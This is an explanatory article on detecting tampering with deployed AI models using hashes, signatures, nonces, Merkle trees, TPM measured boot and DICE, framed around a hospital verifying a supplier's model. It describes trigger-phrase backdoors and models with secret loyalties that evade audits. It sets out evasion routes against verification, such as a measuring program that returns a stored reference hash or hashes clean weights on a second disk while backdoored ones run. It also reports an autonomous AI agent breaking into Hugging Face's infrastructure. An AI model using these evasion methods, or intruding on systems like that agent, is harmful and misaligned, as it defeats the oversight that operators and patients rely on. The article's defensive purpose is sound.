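# Cryptographic fingerprints of deployed AI systems: detecting tampering with hashes, nonces and physical unclonable functions

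## What is fingerprinted, and what the verifier needs to know

A cryptographic fingerprint of a computer system is a short value that a program computes from the system's software and data, and it changes whenever they change. Someone who recorded the value while the system was in a known state can request it again later and compare the two. Engineers have long used such values to check downloads and to decide which laptops may join an office network. In an AI system, they can also be used to detect changes to the model's weights, a file of billions of numbers that nobody can check by reading.

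Fingerprints help a verifier check an AI system's integrity. *AI Integrity*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the word to mean freedom from secret or unauthorized changes that could compromise the system's behaviour. Integrity is separate from secrecy, because a thief who copies the weights breaches their confidentiality without changing any fingerprint.

Questioning a model and watching for odd answers is a poor way to detect tampering by a careful attacker. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, it is already possible to train open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) to serve a hidden principal in ways that escape black-box audits, which examine only inputs and outputs. A fingerprint instead shows whether the model's bytes have changed,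 but not whether the model behaves well.

### The parts that can change

A user sees a chat window or a programming interface. The stack behind it has at least seven parts, and an attacker can do harm through any of them.

| Part | What it is | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Extra training makes the model write insecure code whenever a trigger phrase appears |
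| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and turns requests into answers | The program sends a copy of every conversation to a third party |
| Settings and system prompt | Switches such as the one for the output filter, and the standing instructions that precede every conversation | One added sentence makes the model recommend a particular supplier |
| Driver | The software through which the operating system controls the AI chip | The driver lets another program read the chip's memory |
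| Firmware | The software built into mainboard and chips, which runs before the operating system | The firmware reinstalls malicious code after every clean installation |
| Chip | The processor that does the arithmetic or guards the keys | A substitute chip leaks its secret keys to whoever made it |
| Enclosure | The case, with its screws and seals | Someone opens the case and attaches a probe to the wires between processor and memory |

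According to *AI Integrity*, backdoors activated by a trigger phrase are already technically feasible. Changing the system prompt takes no skill, only permission to edit a text file. The danger of a change depends little on the size of the part changed. A prompt of a few kilobytes can steer a model whose weights fill a disk, so guarding only the weights is not enough.

Weights, code, settings, driver and firmware are data, so a program can read them and compute a fingerprint. The chip and the enclosure are physical objects, so hashing files will not reveal that someone has swapped the chip or opened the enclosure. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) note in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, a survey of small networked devices, that a device can be compromised even if all its chips are authentic, because someone may have modified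 or replaced another part.

### Six terms, and the problem each one solves

A hospital might use a model on another company's server to summarise patient letters. The server holds 128 GiB (2³⁷ bytes) of weights, enough for about 69 billion parameters at two bytes each. The hospital approved the model in spring and now wants to check that the weights have not changed. Asking for a full copy each time is impractical because the file is huge and the company is unlikely to share its model.

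A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash or digest. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash, some four billion times smaller than the weights, and changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts the comparison with a fingerprint in its glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*. The comparison depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

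A hash alone doesn't show who sent it, because anyone who has seen the right value can send it. With a *message authentication code* (MAC), the sender computes a short tag from the data and a secret key, and the receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares. Because the hospital also holds the key, it could have made the tag itself, so the tag wouldn't prove to a regulator or a court that the sender made it. For this reason, NIST, in *message authentication code (MAC)*, credits MACs with providing authenticity and integrity but not with preventing a sender from later denying having sent the data.

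A *digital signature* is made with a private key and checked with a public key, so the hospital can verify a signature it could not have produced. This also provides a protection that a MAC lacks, which NIST lists as non-repudiation in *digital signature*.

A public key is only a number, so the hospital still has to learn whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The signer is a party the hospital already trusts, which for server hardware is typically the manufacturer.

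A *nonce* is a number that its sender uses only once. The hospital puts one in its request and checks that the reply contains it, so a recording of an earlier reply will fail the check. The hospital's nonce should also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess it can prepare a reply in advance. NIST, in *nonce*, notes that a challenge should be unpredictable, although a nonce in general need not be.

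The private key is ordinarily stored in the chip's permanent memory, from which a well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract it. A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit or object whose responses depend on random differences in manufacture, so two chips of the same design respond differently. A chip with a PUF can derive its key from these responses instead of storing it.

### The bare protocol

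With these pieces the check takes five steps. Write W for the weights that the hospital approved and H for the hash function.

1. In spring the hospital obtains H(W) from a source it trusts and keeps these 32 bytes as the reference value r.
2. On the day of the check the hospital draws a random nonce n and sends it to the server.
3. The server reads all 128 GiB and computes the measurement m = H(W′), where W′ stands for whatever weights it now holds.
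4. With its private attestation key the server signs the measurement and the nonce together, s = Sign(m ‖ n), where ‖ means that one value follows directly on the other. It returns m, n and s, which make up the attestation report.
5. The hospital checks that s is a valid signature on m ‖ n under the server's public key, that n is the nonce it has just sent, and that m = r.

Here the server is the prover and the hospital is the verifier. If the signature fails, the report did not come from the expected key, or someone changed it in transit. A wrong nonce suggests that the report is an old one. If m differs from r, the weights have changed, but the hospital can't tell from the hash how they changed, or whether the cause was an honest update by the company or sabotage. The hospital checks the other data in the stack the same way, comparing each item's measurement with its own reference value.

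The standard description of this exchange is *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9334* calls the prover the "Attester" and what it sends "Evidence", and separates the verifier from the "Relying Party" that acts on the verifier's verdict. The hospital is both verifier and Relying Party. The separation matters in one of the document's examples, where the worried party is the model's owner. A manufacturer ships an encrypted model to customers' devices, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that has passed the check.

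The verifier needs three things beforehand: the reference value, the prover's public key with some reason to believe that the key is the prover's, and a rule for judging the report. The rule may be looser than strict equality. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a set of acceptable values, which a verifier would want where several approved versions are in use. A manufacturer's certificate may not be enough to link the key to the prover, since it may show only that some genuine chip of that make signed the report. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a company that admits only its own laptops to its network has to know more than that a laptop is healthy and of the right brand. The hospital likewise needs to know that the answer came from its own server rather than another well-maintained one.

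Besides relying on this information, the verifier assumes that the component that measures and signs inside the server does so faithfully. How safe this assumption is depends on who might want to cheat.

### Four attackers

The weakest attacker is an outsider who breaks into a storage system or download site and replaces the weights with his own version, but has no control over the server that later loads them. The bare protocol works best against him, because the server correctly measures the wrong file and m no longer equals r. Sites that distribute models are an obvious target. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for public download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with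 public models. A user with hashes of the files from before the intrusion could check that finding himself. He would need to be sure the hashes were that old, and OpenAI, to which The Record linked the attack, did not say how long the agent had access before anyone detected it.

An administrator of the machine can replace the weights, the inference code, the prompt and even the program that measures them. If the attestation key is stored in an ordinary file, the administrator can also sign with it. Someone who has stolen the administrator's password can do the same. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases even a device's owner must be unable to extract the keys or modify the part that produces the evidence.

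An attacker who physically possesses the server can also tap the connections between chips, disturb a chip's power supply to cause errors, or open the chip's package to look for the key. A verifier may therefore reasonably trust a device in its own locked room but not an identical one in someone else's, and it can narrow its rule for judging reports to accept only those from devices in its custody.

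An insider in the supply chain can act before the verifier has recorded anything. At the chip factory, an insider might copy attestation keys on their way into the chips, and could then sign reports for servers that do not exist. Factories that generate keys outside the chip have to hold each key in readable form at some point. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the protection at that point ranges from a secure area within the silicon to a building with locked doors. At the model's developer, an insider might plant a backdoor before anyone computes the reference value r. Every later check will then succeed, because r is the hash of the backdoored model.

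The ranking is rough, because a factory worker may have no way to access a particular server in a particular month, while its administrator can do so from a desk.

### An inspector's record

An early version of the idea for AI came from arms control. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how inspectors could confirm, for example, that a military drone leaves the decision to fire to a human. An inspection's findings may not hold for long, because the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt proposes that the inspector hash the code after examining it and keep the hash as a "record" of what the code should be. On the next visit, the inspector hashes the code again, and if the two hashes differ, someone has altered the code.

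States guard such code closely, and the hash also helps keep it secret from inspectors, because nobody can work back from the hash to the code. Mittelsteadt illustrates the compression with the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words in the King James Version become a string of 64 characters. Instead of the whole drone, the record could cover only a "verification zone", a subsystem such as weapons release that the owner has agreed to open to inspectors.

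He also describes a "hashing device" inside the drone that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. He calls the device theoretical and admits that it would be somewhat invasive. It would replace occasional inspection with nearly continuous monitoring, which the hospital also wants for its server.

The challenge Mittelsteadt discusses for hashing is that somebody might break the hash function and write altered code that produces the old hash. He thinks this is immensely improbable and points to Bitcoin, which depends on a hash function that nobody has cracked despite the money to be made. That seems right, but a cheating state would probably try something else first. The state under inspection owns, administers and stores the drone, and quite possibly built it, so it has the powers of the administrator, the possessor and the supplier together. Mittelsteadt's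 sketch of the device has no nonce or signing key, and nothing in it ties the broadcast hash to the code the drone actually runs. He concedes that, in general, an actor with enough will and resources will find a way around verification methods. His more modest standard is that verification should catch a violation in time to respond, or at least leave the violator unsure of getting away with it.

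### When the machine measures itself

The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. The server's administrator could replace W with a backdoored version and change the measuring program to return a stored 32-byte copy of r without reading the weights. If the program can use the attestation key, it signs r together with today's nonce, and all three of the hospital's comparisons succeed.

The hospital could instead ask for H(n ‖ W), a hash over the nonce and the weights together, which nobody can prepare in advance. But the administrator could keep the original weights on a second disk and have the program hash those, while the model that reads the patients' letters runs from the first disk. The hash would be fresh and correct, but it would not cover the weights in use.

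This kind of deception has a precedent in industrial sabotage. Banerjee, who writes on attacks against AI integrity, cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

Birkholz and colleagues require that the part being measured have no way to deceive the part that measures it. They want the two isolated from each other, with the signing key on the measuring side. But the measuring part is also software or hardware that someone could have altered, and adding another part to measure it raises the same doubt. The series has to stop at a component about which nothing produces any evidence, called a root of trust. To judge whether that component behaves correctly, the verifier can rely only on the manufacturer's assurance or its own examination of the device.

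## Hashing the model's weights and code

Even an honest measuring component relies on the hash function to detect tampering, because altered weights that hash to the reference value r would pass every check. How hard it is to craft such weights depends on which files the attacker can choose.

### What an attacker would have to find

NIST's *Hash Functions* expects three properties of an approved hash function. Each makes a different search infeasible.

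| Property | What the attacker starts with | What he must find | Work for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | A hash value only | Any input with that hash | About 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | A particular file | A different file with the same hash | About 2²⁵⁶, less for very long files |
| Collision resistance | Nothing, so he may choose both files | Any two different files with the same hash | About 2¹²⁸ |

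A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, so a random input hits a given hash with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Finding a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash, takes fewer attempts because each new hash may match any earlier one. Among 2¹²⁸ hashes there are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, which gives a fair chance that one pair matches. Even so, a billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would need about eleven billion years to compute 2¹²⁸ hashes.

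The second figure is somewhat lower for very long files. NIST reduces the exponent by the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. The hospital's 128 GiB of weights make 2³¹ such blocks, so the figure falls to 2²²⁵.

An outsider who replaces the weights on a download site needs a second preimage, because the hospital already has r and the new file must hash to it. The model's supplier has an easier task. It could prepare two versions with the same hash, one harmless and one with a backdoor, then submit the harmless one for approval and later install the other. Since the supplier chooses both files, only collision resistance protects the hospital, and the attacker's work falls from 2²²⁵ to 2¹²⁸.

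Preimage resistance mainly keeps hashed data secret. It protects the drone's code in Mittelsteadt's proposal, but not data that someone can guess. A settings file with ten on/off switches has only 1,024 possible contents, and anyone who sees its hash can try them all. A supplier can keep such a file secret by adding a long random value to it before hashing.

The older function SHA-1 has lost its collision resistance but kept the other protections. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, because of a published attack and because brute force was becoming more feasible. Wain (2026) notes in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* that cryptographers have since computed collisions for the full function. Yet NIST still rates SHA-1's preimage resistance at the full 160 bits. A dishonest supplier might therefore be able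 to exploit SHA-1, but an outsider, who has to match an existing file, still could not.

### How much margin SHA-256 has left

SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for collisions stood at 31 steps from 2013 until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. Such attacks can be purely theoretical, needing fewer operations than brute force but still far too many to run. The record for practical collisions also rose that year, from 31 steps to 35, with *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Soon afterwards, the preprint *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a 38-step attack that would take about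 2¹⁰⁴ operations. It also reduced the work for 36 steps to about 2⁵⁸ operations, few enough for someone to find a real collision. The 39 steps in the title refer to the related function SHA-512, and the method doesn't work on 39 steps of SHA-256.

Preimage attacks reach more steps but save little work compared with guessing. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the record from 45 steps to 47. According to Wain, the 47-step attack has a complexity of 2^255.6, about a quarter less than guessing. Wain's own attacks find actual preimages, but only for 19 and 20 steps. The 20-step search takes about 191 hours on a single 10-core processor, and he states that it does not threaten the full function.

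So the hospital can rely on SHA-256 today. But researchers gained seven steps in a few months after more than a decade without any, and a reference value may have to last for years. On the day it approves the weights, the hospital could have the supplier compute a second hash with an unrelated function. The second hash can't be derived from the first, and the original file may be gone by the time it is needed.

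SHA-3, which NIST standardised as an alternative to the SHA-2 family, is the obvious candidate for the second hash. It is based on a design named Keccak. According to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026), the researchers behind the Ethereum blockchain compared five hashes for their own long-term use and recommended a member of the Keccak family. They wanted the largest public record of attempted attacks and a wide security margin, and they rejected the fast function BLAKE3 because its record was sparse and it has only seven rounds. Keccak-256 runs more slowly than SHA-256 on ordinary processors, but this matters little because the hospital would compute the hash only occasionally.

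Quantum computers threaten today's common signatures far more than they threaten hashes. The known quantum search method would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸. By early December 2026, US agencies and companies including Google and Microsoft had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such computers, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. For the hospital, the signature on the report would be the first part of the protocol to replace.

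### A chain, a tree and a sum

SHA-256 works through its input as a chain, a construction that cryptographers call Merkle–Damgård. It first pads the data to a whole number of 64-byte blocks, M₁ to Mₖ, and includes the data's length in the padding. Starting from a fixed value h₀, it then computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ) for i = 1, …, k, and H(M) = hₖ.

Here f is the compression function, which turns the previous 32-byte value and the next block into a new 32-byte value. A change in any block alters every value after it, including the last.

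Because each step depends on the result of the one before, a processor with 64 cores hashes one file no faster than one with a single core of the same speed. The hospital's weights require more than two billion sequential steps. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that pace, 128 GiB would take about seven minutes, which is tolerable once a month but a nuisance every time the server loads the model.

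The chain is also why the nonce should come before the weights in the hash, as in H(n ‖ W). With H(W ‖ n), a dishonest server could process W once, keep the 32-byte intermediate value and delete the weights. It could then answer every later challenge by adding the new nonce to the end of the chain.

A *Merkle tree* removes the waiting. The program cuts the data into blocks B₁ to Bₖ, hashes each one independently, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

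leaf: xᵢ = H(0 ‖ Bᵢ)

inner node: y = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a block of data. Thousands of processor threads can hash leaves at the same time. With blocks of 1 MiB, the hospital's 128 GiB give 131,072 (2¹⁷) leaves, and the root lies 17 levels above them. The leaf hashes occupy 4 MiB in total.

A verifier that has the root can check one block without reading the rest. It needs the block and 17 hashes, one for the neighbouring node at each level, totalling 17 × 32 = 544 bytes. It hashes the block, joins the result to the first neighbour's hash, hashes again, and repeats this at each level up to the root. It uses the block's number, written as 17 binary digits, to determine whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. It then compares the computed root with its reference value, and the two will differ if even one bit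 of the block is wrong.

The hospital would probably never receive such a block, because the supplier keeps its model private. But a loading program on the server can use the tree to check each block while reading it from disk, and stop at the first bad one. After a legitimate update to one block, the supplier recomputes one leaf and 17 inner nodes instead of rehashing the whole file.

Checking only a random sample of blocks is mostly unwise because it can easily miss a small change. If an attacker has altered 1 per cent of the blocks, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary retraining, which changes weights throughout a model, would almost certainly be detected. But an attacker who changes only one block has about one chance in 440 of being caught by the same sample.

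A *lattice hash* replaces the tree with a sum. The program hashes each block to a list of n numbers of d bits each, and adds the lists position by position:

LtHash(B₁, …, Bₖ) = h(1 ‖ B₁) + h(2 ‖ B₂) + … + h(k ‖ Bₖ) mod 2ᵈ.

The "mod 2ᵈ" means the program drops any carry beyond d bits. With 16-bit numbers, 65,530 + 10 gives 4. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so each hash has to include its block's number. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange the blocks unnoticed. When block i changes, the program subtracts the old term and adds the new one, without needing any other part of the file.

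Facebook adopted the method to protect updates that it copies to many machines. It said in *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) that traditional methods can reduce efficiency and scalability. In *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing*, Lewi, Kim and colleagues (2019) chose parameters that give at least 200 bits of security. That level of security requires a long digest, because an attacker who controls many blocks can look for a combination whose changes cancel out in the sum. The digest in a worked example in *homomorphic hash* is 2,048 bytes, 64 times as long as a SHA-256 hash.

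### Hashing the weights on the GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, a software library that does the hashing on Nvidia GPUs too. A GPU can run thousands of threads at once, so it suits the tree and the sum much better than the chain. Hashing on the GPU also works when a server loads weights directly from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU.

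Sentry gives each thread one block, by default 8,192 bytes, and then combines the results in pairs. The difficulty is that a model in GPU memory isn't one continuous stretch of data. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, stores each layer's numbers wherever it finds space. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways around this:

- *Coalesced* hashing first copies all the layers into one continuous stretch. This needs as much extra memory as the model itself, another 128 GiB in the hospital's case.
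- *Per-layer* hashing computes a hash for each layer and combines these into one for the model. It is usually the slowest, especially for models with many small layers.
- *In-place* hashing uses a table of addresses to read the layers where they are. It was the fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

The largest reported speedup for models was 269 times, for GPT2-XL hashed with SHA-3 on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The baseline was the hashing procedure of the signing tool Sigstore on a 64-core AMD Threadripper. With SHA-256, the best speedup on the same card was lower, at 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, though an A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times. The baseline is rather weak, since sequential hashing leaves most of a 64-core processor idle. A tree hash spread over all 64 cores would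 have been a harder comparison, and would have made clear how much of the gain comes from the GPU and how much from the tree.

GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested. The hospital's model takes up about sixteen times as much space and would need at least three such GPUs, so the server would also have to combine their hashes. A tree allows this because each GPU can compute its own branches.

Sentry uses the lattice hash for training data because training programs shuffle examples and often mix several sources, and a running sum for each source comes out the same in any order. Gan and Ghodsi report a speedup of up to 180 times for the time-critical part of authenticating a dataset. The whole data pipeline, which also loads and transforms the examples, became up to 27 times faster for a set of small images and 10 times faster for a set of texts.

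Sentry's lattice digest is only 64 bytes, so the 200-bit security level that Lewi and colleagues calculated for their parameters doesn't apply to it. A tree seems the safer choice for model weights, since it is also available and fast.

Sentry's threat model covers an attacker who changes a model or dataset at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether by intercepting it in transit, breaking into the site that hosts it or altering the copy on the user's disk. The last case includes insiders, and Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. The two argue for checking a model every time it is loaded, which is practical only if the check is quick.

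Gan and Ghodsi assume, however, that whoever runs the verification is honest and that their machine is secure. This suits a company checking a model it has downloaded for its own use, but the hospital wants to check the same administrators who would run Sentry. Hashing in GPU memory makes it harder to substitute clean weights from a second disk, but an administrator who controls the program can still make it report a false hash, or change the weights after it has finished. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that secure enclaves on the GPU, areas isolated from the rest of the machine, could relax the assumption.

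### When the same model gives a different hash

A neural network's weights can be hashed even though the network can answer the same question differently each time, because the weights are fixed bytes in storage, like a photograph or a spreadsheet. The answers vary because the program usually picks each word partly at random, and because chips may add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Neither of these changes the weights. Hashing them involves only exact operations on bits and whole numbers, with no rounding, and Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four different types of GPU. A model that keeps learning while in use would need a new reference value each time its weights changed.

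A more practical problem is that the same weights can be stored as different bytes. Two file formats may hold the same numbers but have different headers. One program may save the layers in the order the model uses them, another alphabetically. A supplier may also split a large model that used to be one file into thirty, a practice called sharding. Each of these differences changes the file's hash without changing the model. A hospital that gets such false alarms every month will soon stop taking them seriously.

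The remedy is a *canonical serialisation*, a fixed rule for turning the model into one stream of bytes before hashing. The rule might sort the layers' tensors (their arrays of numbers) by name and write out each one's name, number type, dimensions and values in a fixed byte order. The names and dimensions have to be included because the same million numbers define a different model when arranged as a 1,000 × 1,000 array than as a 500 × 2,000 one. Format, order and sharding then no longer affect the hash. Gan and Ghodsi do something similar for datasets by hashing an image's raw values before any encoding for storage.

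A canonical hash covers only what the rule includes. Some model formats let a file contain code that runs when someone opens it, and a hash of the tensors alone would miss malicious code of this kind. It is therefore sensible to hash the file exactly as it arrived, before opening it, and to hash the tensors after loading.

Hashing each layer separately shows which layers have changed, whereas a single hash shows only that something has. If a supplier retrains the last few layers and leaves the others frozen, the hospital can confirm that only those few have changed. The extra hashes add little data. Sentry's signed record grows from 558 bytes with one hash to 294 KB for a model with 932 layers. Layer hashes also still work when a model is sharded, as long as each layer stays whole. Some servers split a single layer across several GPUs, or merge layers to run faster. The hashing program then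 has to either restore the original arrangement first or use reference values made for the new one.

Quantisation, by contrast, changes the numbers themselves. It stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 8 shrinks the hospital's model from 128 GiB to about 64 GiB, and no serialisation rule can make the two versions match. The supplier can publish a separate reference value for each quantised version. Alternatively, anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion and hash the result, provided the conversion program always produces exactly the same output. Neither method shows that the smaller model behaves like the larger one, so the hospital should test it again before approving it.

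### Code and settings

The inference code and settings take far less time to hash than the weights, but they consist of many files. The usual solution is a manifest, a sorted list of every file's path and hash, which the program then hashes as well. If r_W, r_C and r_S are the hashes of the weights, the code manifest and the settings, a single value can cover all three:

R = H(r_W ‖ r_C ‖ r_S).

The hospital should keep the three separate values too, so that it can tell which part has changed.

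The manifest must also cover any adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server applies on top of the main model. An adapter can change the model's behaviour considerably without changing r_W. Logs, temporary data and other files that change constantly have to be left out. Each exclusion needs care, because an attacker can hide a change in any file that the server reads but the manifest omits.

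## Recording what a machine loads as it starts

An administrator can also replace the hashing program itself with one that always reports r. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide for makers and operators of network equipment. They note that malicious software on a machine may also prevent it from reporting the infection.

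The usual defence depends on the order in which programs start. When the server starts, one small program runs first and loads the next, which loads another. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, and stores the hash where the next one can't erase it. A malicious program's hash is therefore recorded before the program runs.

### One stage hashes the next

On a typical server, the mainboard's firmware starts a loader, the loader starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else, including the inference code. Each stage copies the next into memory, hashes the copy and records the hash before handing over control. It should hash the copy in memory because someone could change the file on disk between hashing it and loading it.

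No earlier stage hashes the first stage, so it is the chain's root of trust. An attacker who could rewrite its code could make it record the genuine loader's hash but start a different loader, and every later value would look normal. The safest place for the code is read-only memory inside a chip, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Many machines instead keep it in rewritable flash memory and accept only updates that the manufacturer has signed. The hospital then also depends on the manufacturer to keep its signing key safe.

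### The extend operation

The hashes need a place that later software cannot overwrite. Most servers use a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip defined by an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. The standard is still under active maintenance, and the latest version of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026. A TPM has between eight and 24 registers for measurements, each with room for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only give the TPM a hash and ask it to *extend* a register:

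R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)).

Suppose the server loads a loader A, a kernel B and an inference program C. A restart sets the register to R₀, which is 32 zero bytes, and the three extensions give

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(A))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(C)).

SHA-256 is impractical to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the pattern. In this version, the measurements of A, B and C are 12, 45 and 30, and an altered kernel, B′, has the measurement 46. Each extension multiplies the register's old value by 10, adds the new measurement, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

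| What the server loads | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 68 | 31 |
| A, B′, C | 12 | 69 | 41 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 53 | 90 |

Changing the kernel changes the second value and the one after it. Loading the same three components in a different order also gives a different result.

In the toy example, the altered kernel can hide the change by extending the register with 20 instead of 30, which takes the register from 69 to 31, the value an unaltered start produces. With SHA-256, the kernel would have to find an x for which H(R₂′ ‖ x) = R₃, where R₂′ is the register's value after the altered kernel's own measurement. That would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The kernel also can't set the register back to zero if only a restart, which runs the first stage again, can do so. Fedorkow and colleagues make this restriction a condition of the whole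 scheme.

The altered kernel can still record false measurements of whatever it loads afterwards, for example by extending the register with the hash of the genuine C while running something else. But the loader has already recorded the kernel's hash, so a verifier that finds an unknown kernel in the record should disregard everything after it.

The older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, which no longer resists collisions, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

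### Replaying the event log

A register value can show that something has changed, but not what. Each stage therefore also adds an entry to an *event log*, with the hash it has just recorded and a short description of where the hash came from. The log is in ordinary memory, without a signature, and privileged software can edit it. The TPM, however, signs the register's value in the attestation report, and the verifier can use this value to check the log:

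1. It starts with R₀.
2. It takes the log's hashes in order and extends its own copy of the register with each one.
3. It compares the result with the register value in the signed report.
4. If the two match, it compares each hash in the log with its reference values.

Suppose the server in the toy example has loaded B′, so its register holds 41. If an attacker edits the log to show 12, 45 and 30, the verifier computes 31, which doesn't match the register. If he leaves the log alone, the verifier computes 41 but finds the unknown measurement 46 in the log. The register covers only the hashes, so he could still change a description, for instance by labelling B′ as a recovery tool. The verifier should therefore judge entries by their hashes.

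When the components and their order are fixed, as they usually are early in start-up, the verifier can compare the register with a single known value and use the log only to explain a mismatch. This stops working once the operating system is running, because it starts many programs at once and their order varies. One register may then combine thousands of measurements, and the verifier has to replay the log and check each entry.

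Spreading the measurements over several registers limits the confusion. By convention, most registers come in pairs, an even-numbered one for code and the next for its settings, so changing a setting doesn't alter the code's register. The verifier needs every entry that went into a register to validate any one of them, so Fedorkow and colleagues suggest keeping rare, important events apart from routine ones. They also point out that administrators can interpret the same entry differently. For example, starting a machine from a removable drive may be a security violation in one organisation and an approved repair in another.

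### Secure boot and measured boot

The chain described so far is *measured boot*, which records each stage's hash before running the stage. *Secure boot* instead checks each stage's digital signature and runs the stage only if the signature is valid.

| The kernel on the disk | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, and approved by the hospital | Starts it | Starts it and records the expected hash |
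| Malicious and unsigned | Refuses it | Starts it and records an unknown hash |
| Signed, but old and with a known flaw | Starts it unless someone has blocked that version | Starts it and records the old version's hash |

Secure boot alone gives the hospital no evidence, because the check takes place inside the server. An administrator might have switched it off or added his own key to the list of accepted signers. Measured boot can reveal this, since one TPM register conventionally records the keys and settings that secure boot used. The two methods work best together, because measured boot alone doesn't stop a malicious kernel from running, and that kernel could copy patients' letters until the hospital next asks for a report.

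### Adding the weights

Measurements at start-up normally cover code and settings, and someone has to extend the chain to include the model. The hospital's supplier could arrange it like this:

1. The kernel hashes the program that loads the weights, extends a register with the hash and starts the program.
2. The program hashes the encrypted weights file and extends the same register.
3. It asks the TPM for the decryption key. The TPM releases the key only if the register holds the value that the supplier specified when locking the key.
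4. The program decrypts the weights and extends the register once more with any fixed value. This moves the register past the required value, so no later program can get the key before the next restart.

Fedorkow and colleagues mention this kind of conditional key release as one reason for assigning particular events to particular registers. If the loader, kernel, loading program or weights file changes, the register value is wrong and the key stays locked, so no remote verifier is needed. An approved update also changes the value, so the supplier has to lock the key again to the new value.

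In step 2 the weights are still encrypted, so the register records the hash of the encrypted file. The program must also hash the decrypted weights if the hospital wants to compare them with r.

Locking up the supplier's key doesn't stop an administrator from running his own backdoored weights, because he doesn't need that key to run them. The hospital could therefore also lock the key that decrypts its patients' letters to the same register. A server with the wrong weights could still run, but it couldn't decrypt the letters.

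Many AI services run in virtual machines. The host system then has to measure the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and the hypervisor has to maintain a separate chain for each one. Fedorkow and colleagues leave this case out of their guide, along with the continuous checking of programs already in memory.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

A TPM can sign with the same attestation key whatever firmware is running, and the registers show what has changed. Many smaller chips have no TPM. For these, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes a method, DICE for short, that makes the key itself depend on the firmware. The chip holds a secret U that no other device shares. Manufacturers can store U in the chip or derive it from a PUF. At every reset, the DICE code does the following:

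1. It hashes the first piece of firmware, F.
2. It combines the result with the secret, for example as K₀ = HMAC(U, H(F)), where HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function.
3. It blocks all access to U until the next reset and erases any traces of U from memory.
4. It starts F and passes K₀ to it.

The firmware can derive a signing key from K₀, and the same firmware on the same chip always produces the same key. Altered firmware F′ receives a different value, HMAC(U, H(F′)), and can't compute the old one because it can no longer read U. Its signatures therefore don't match the public key the verifier has on file. The standard also allows the simpler formula H(U ‖ H(F)), but HMAC protects U better.

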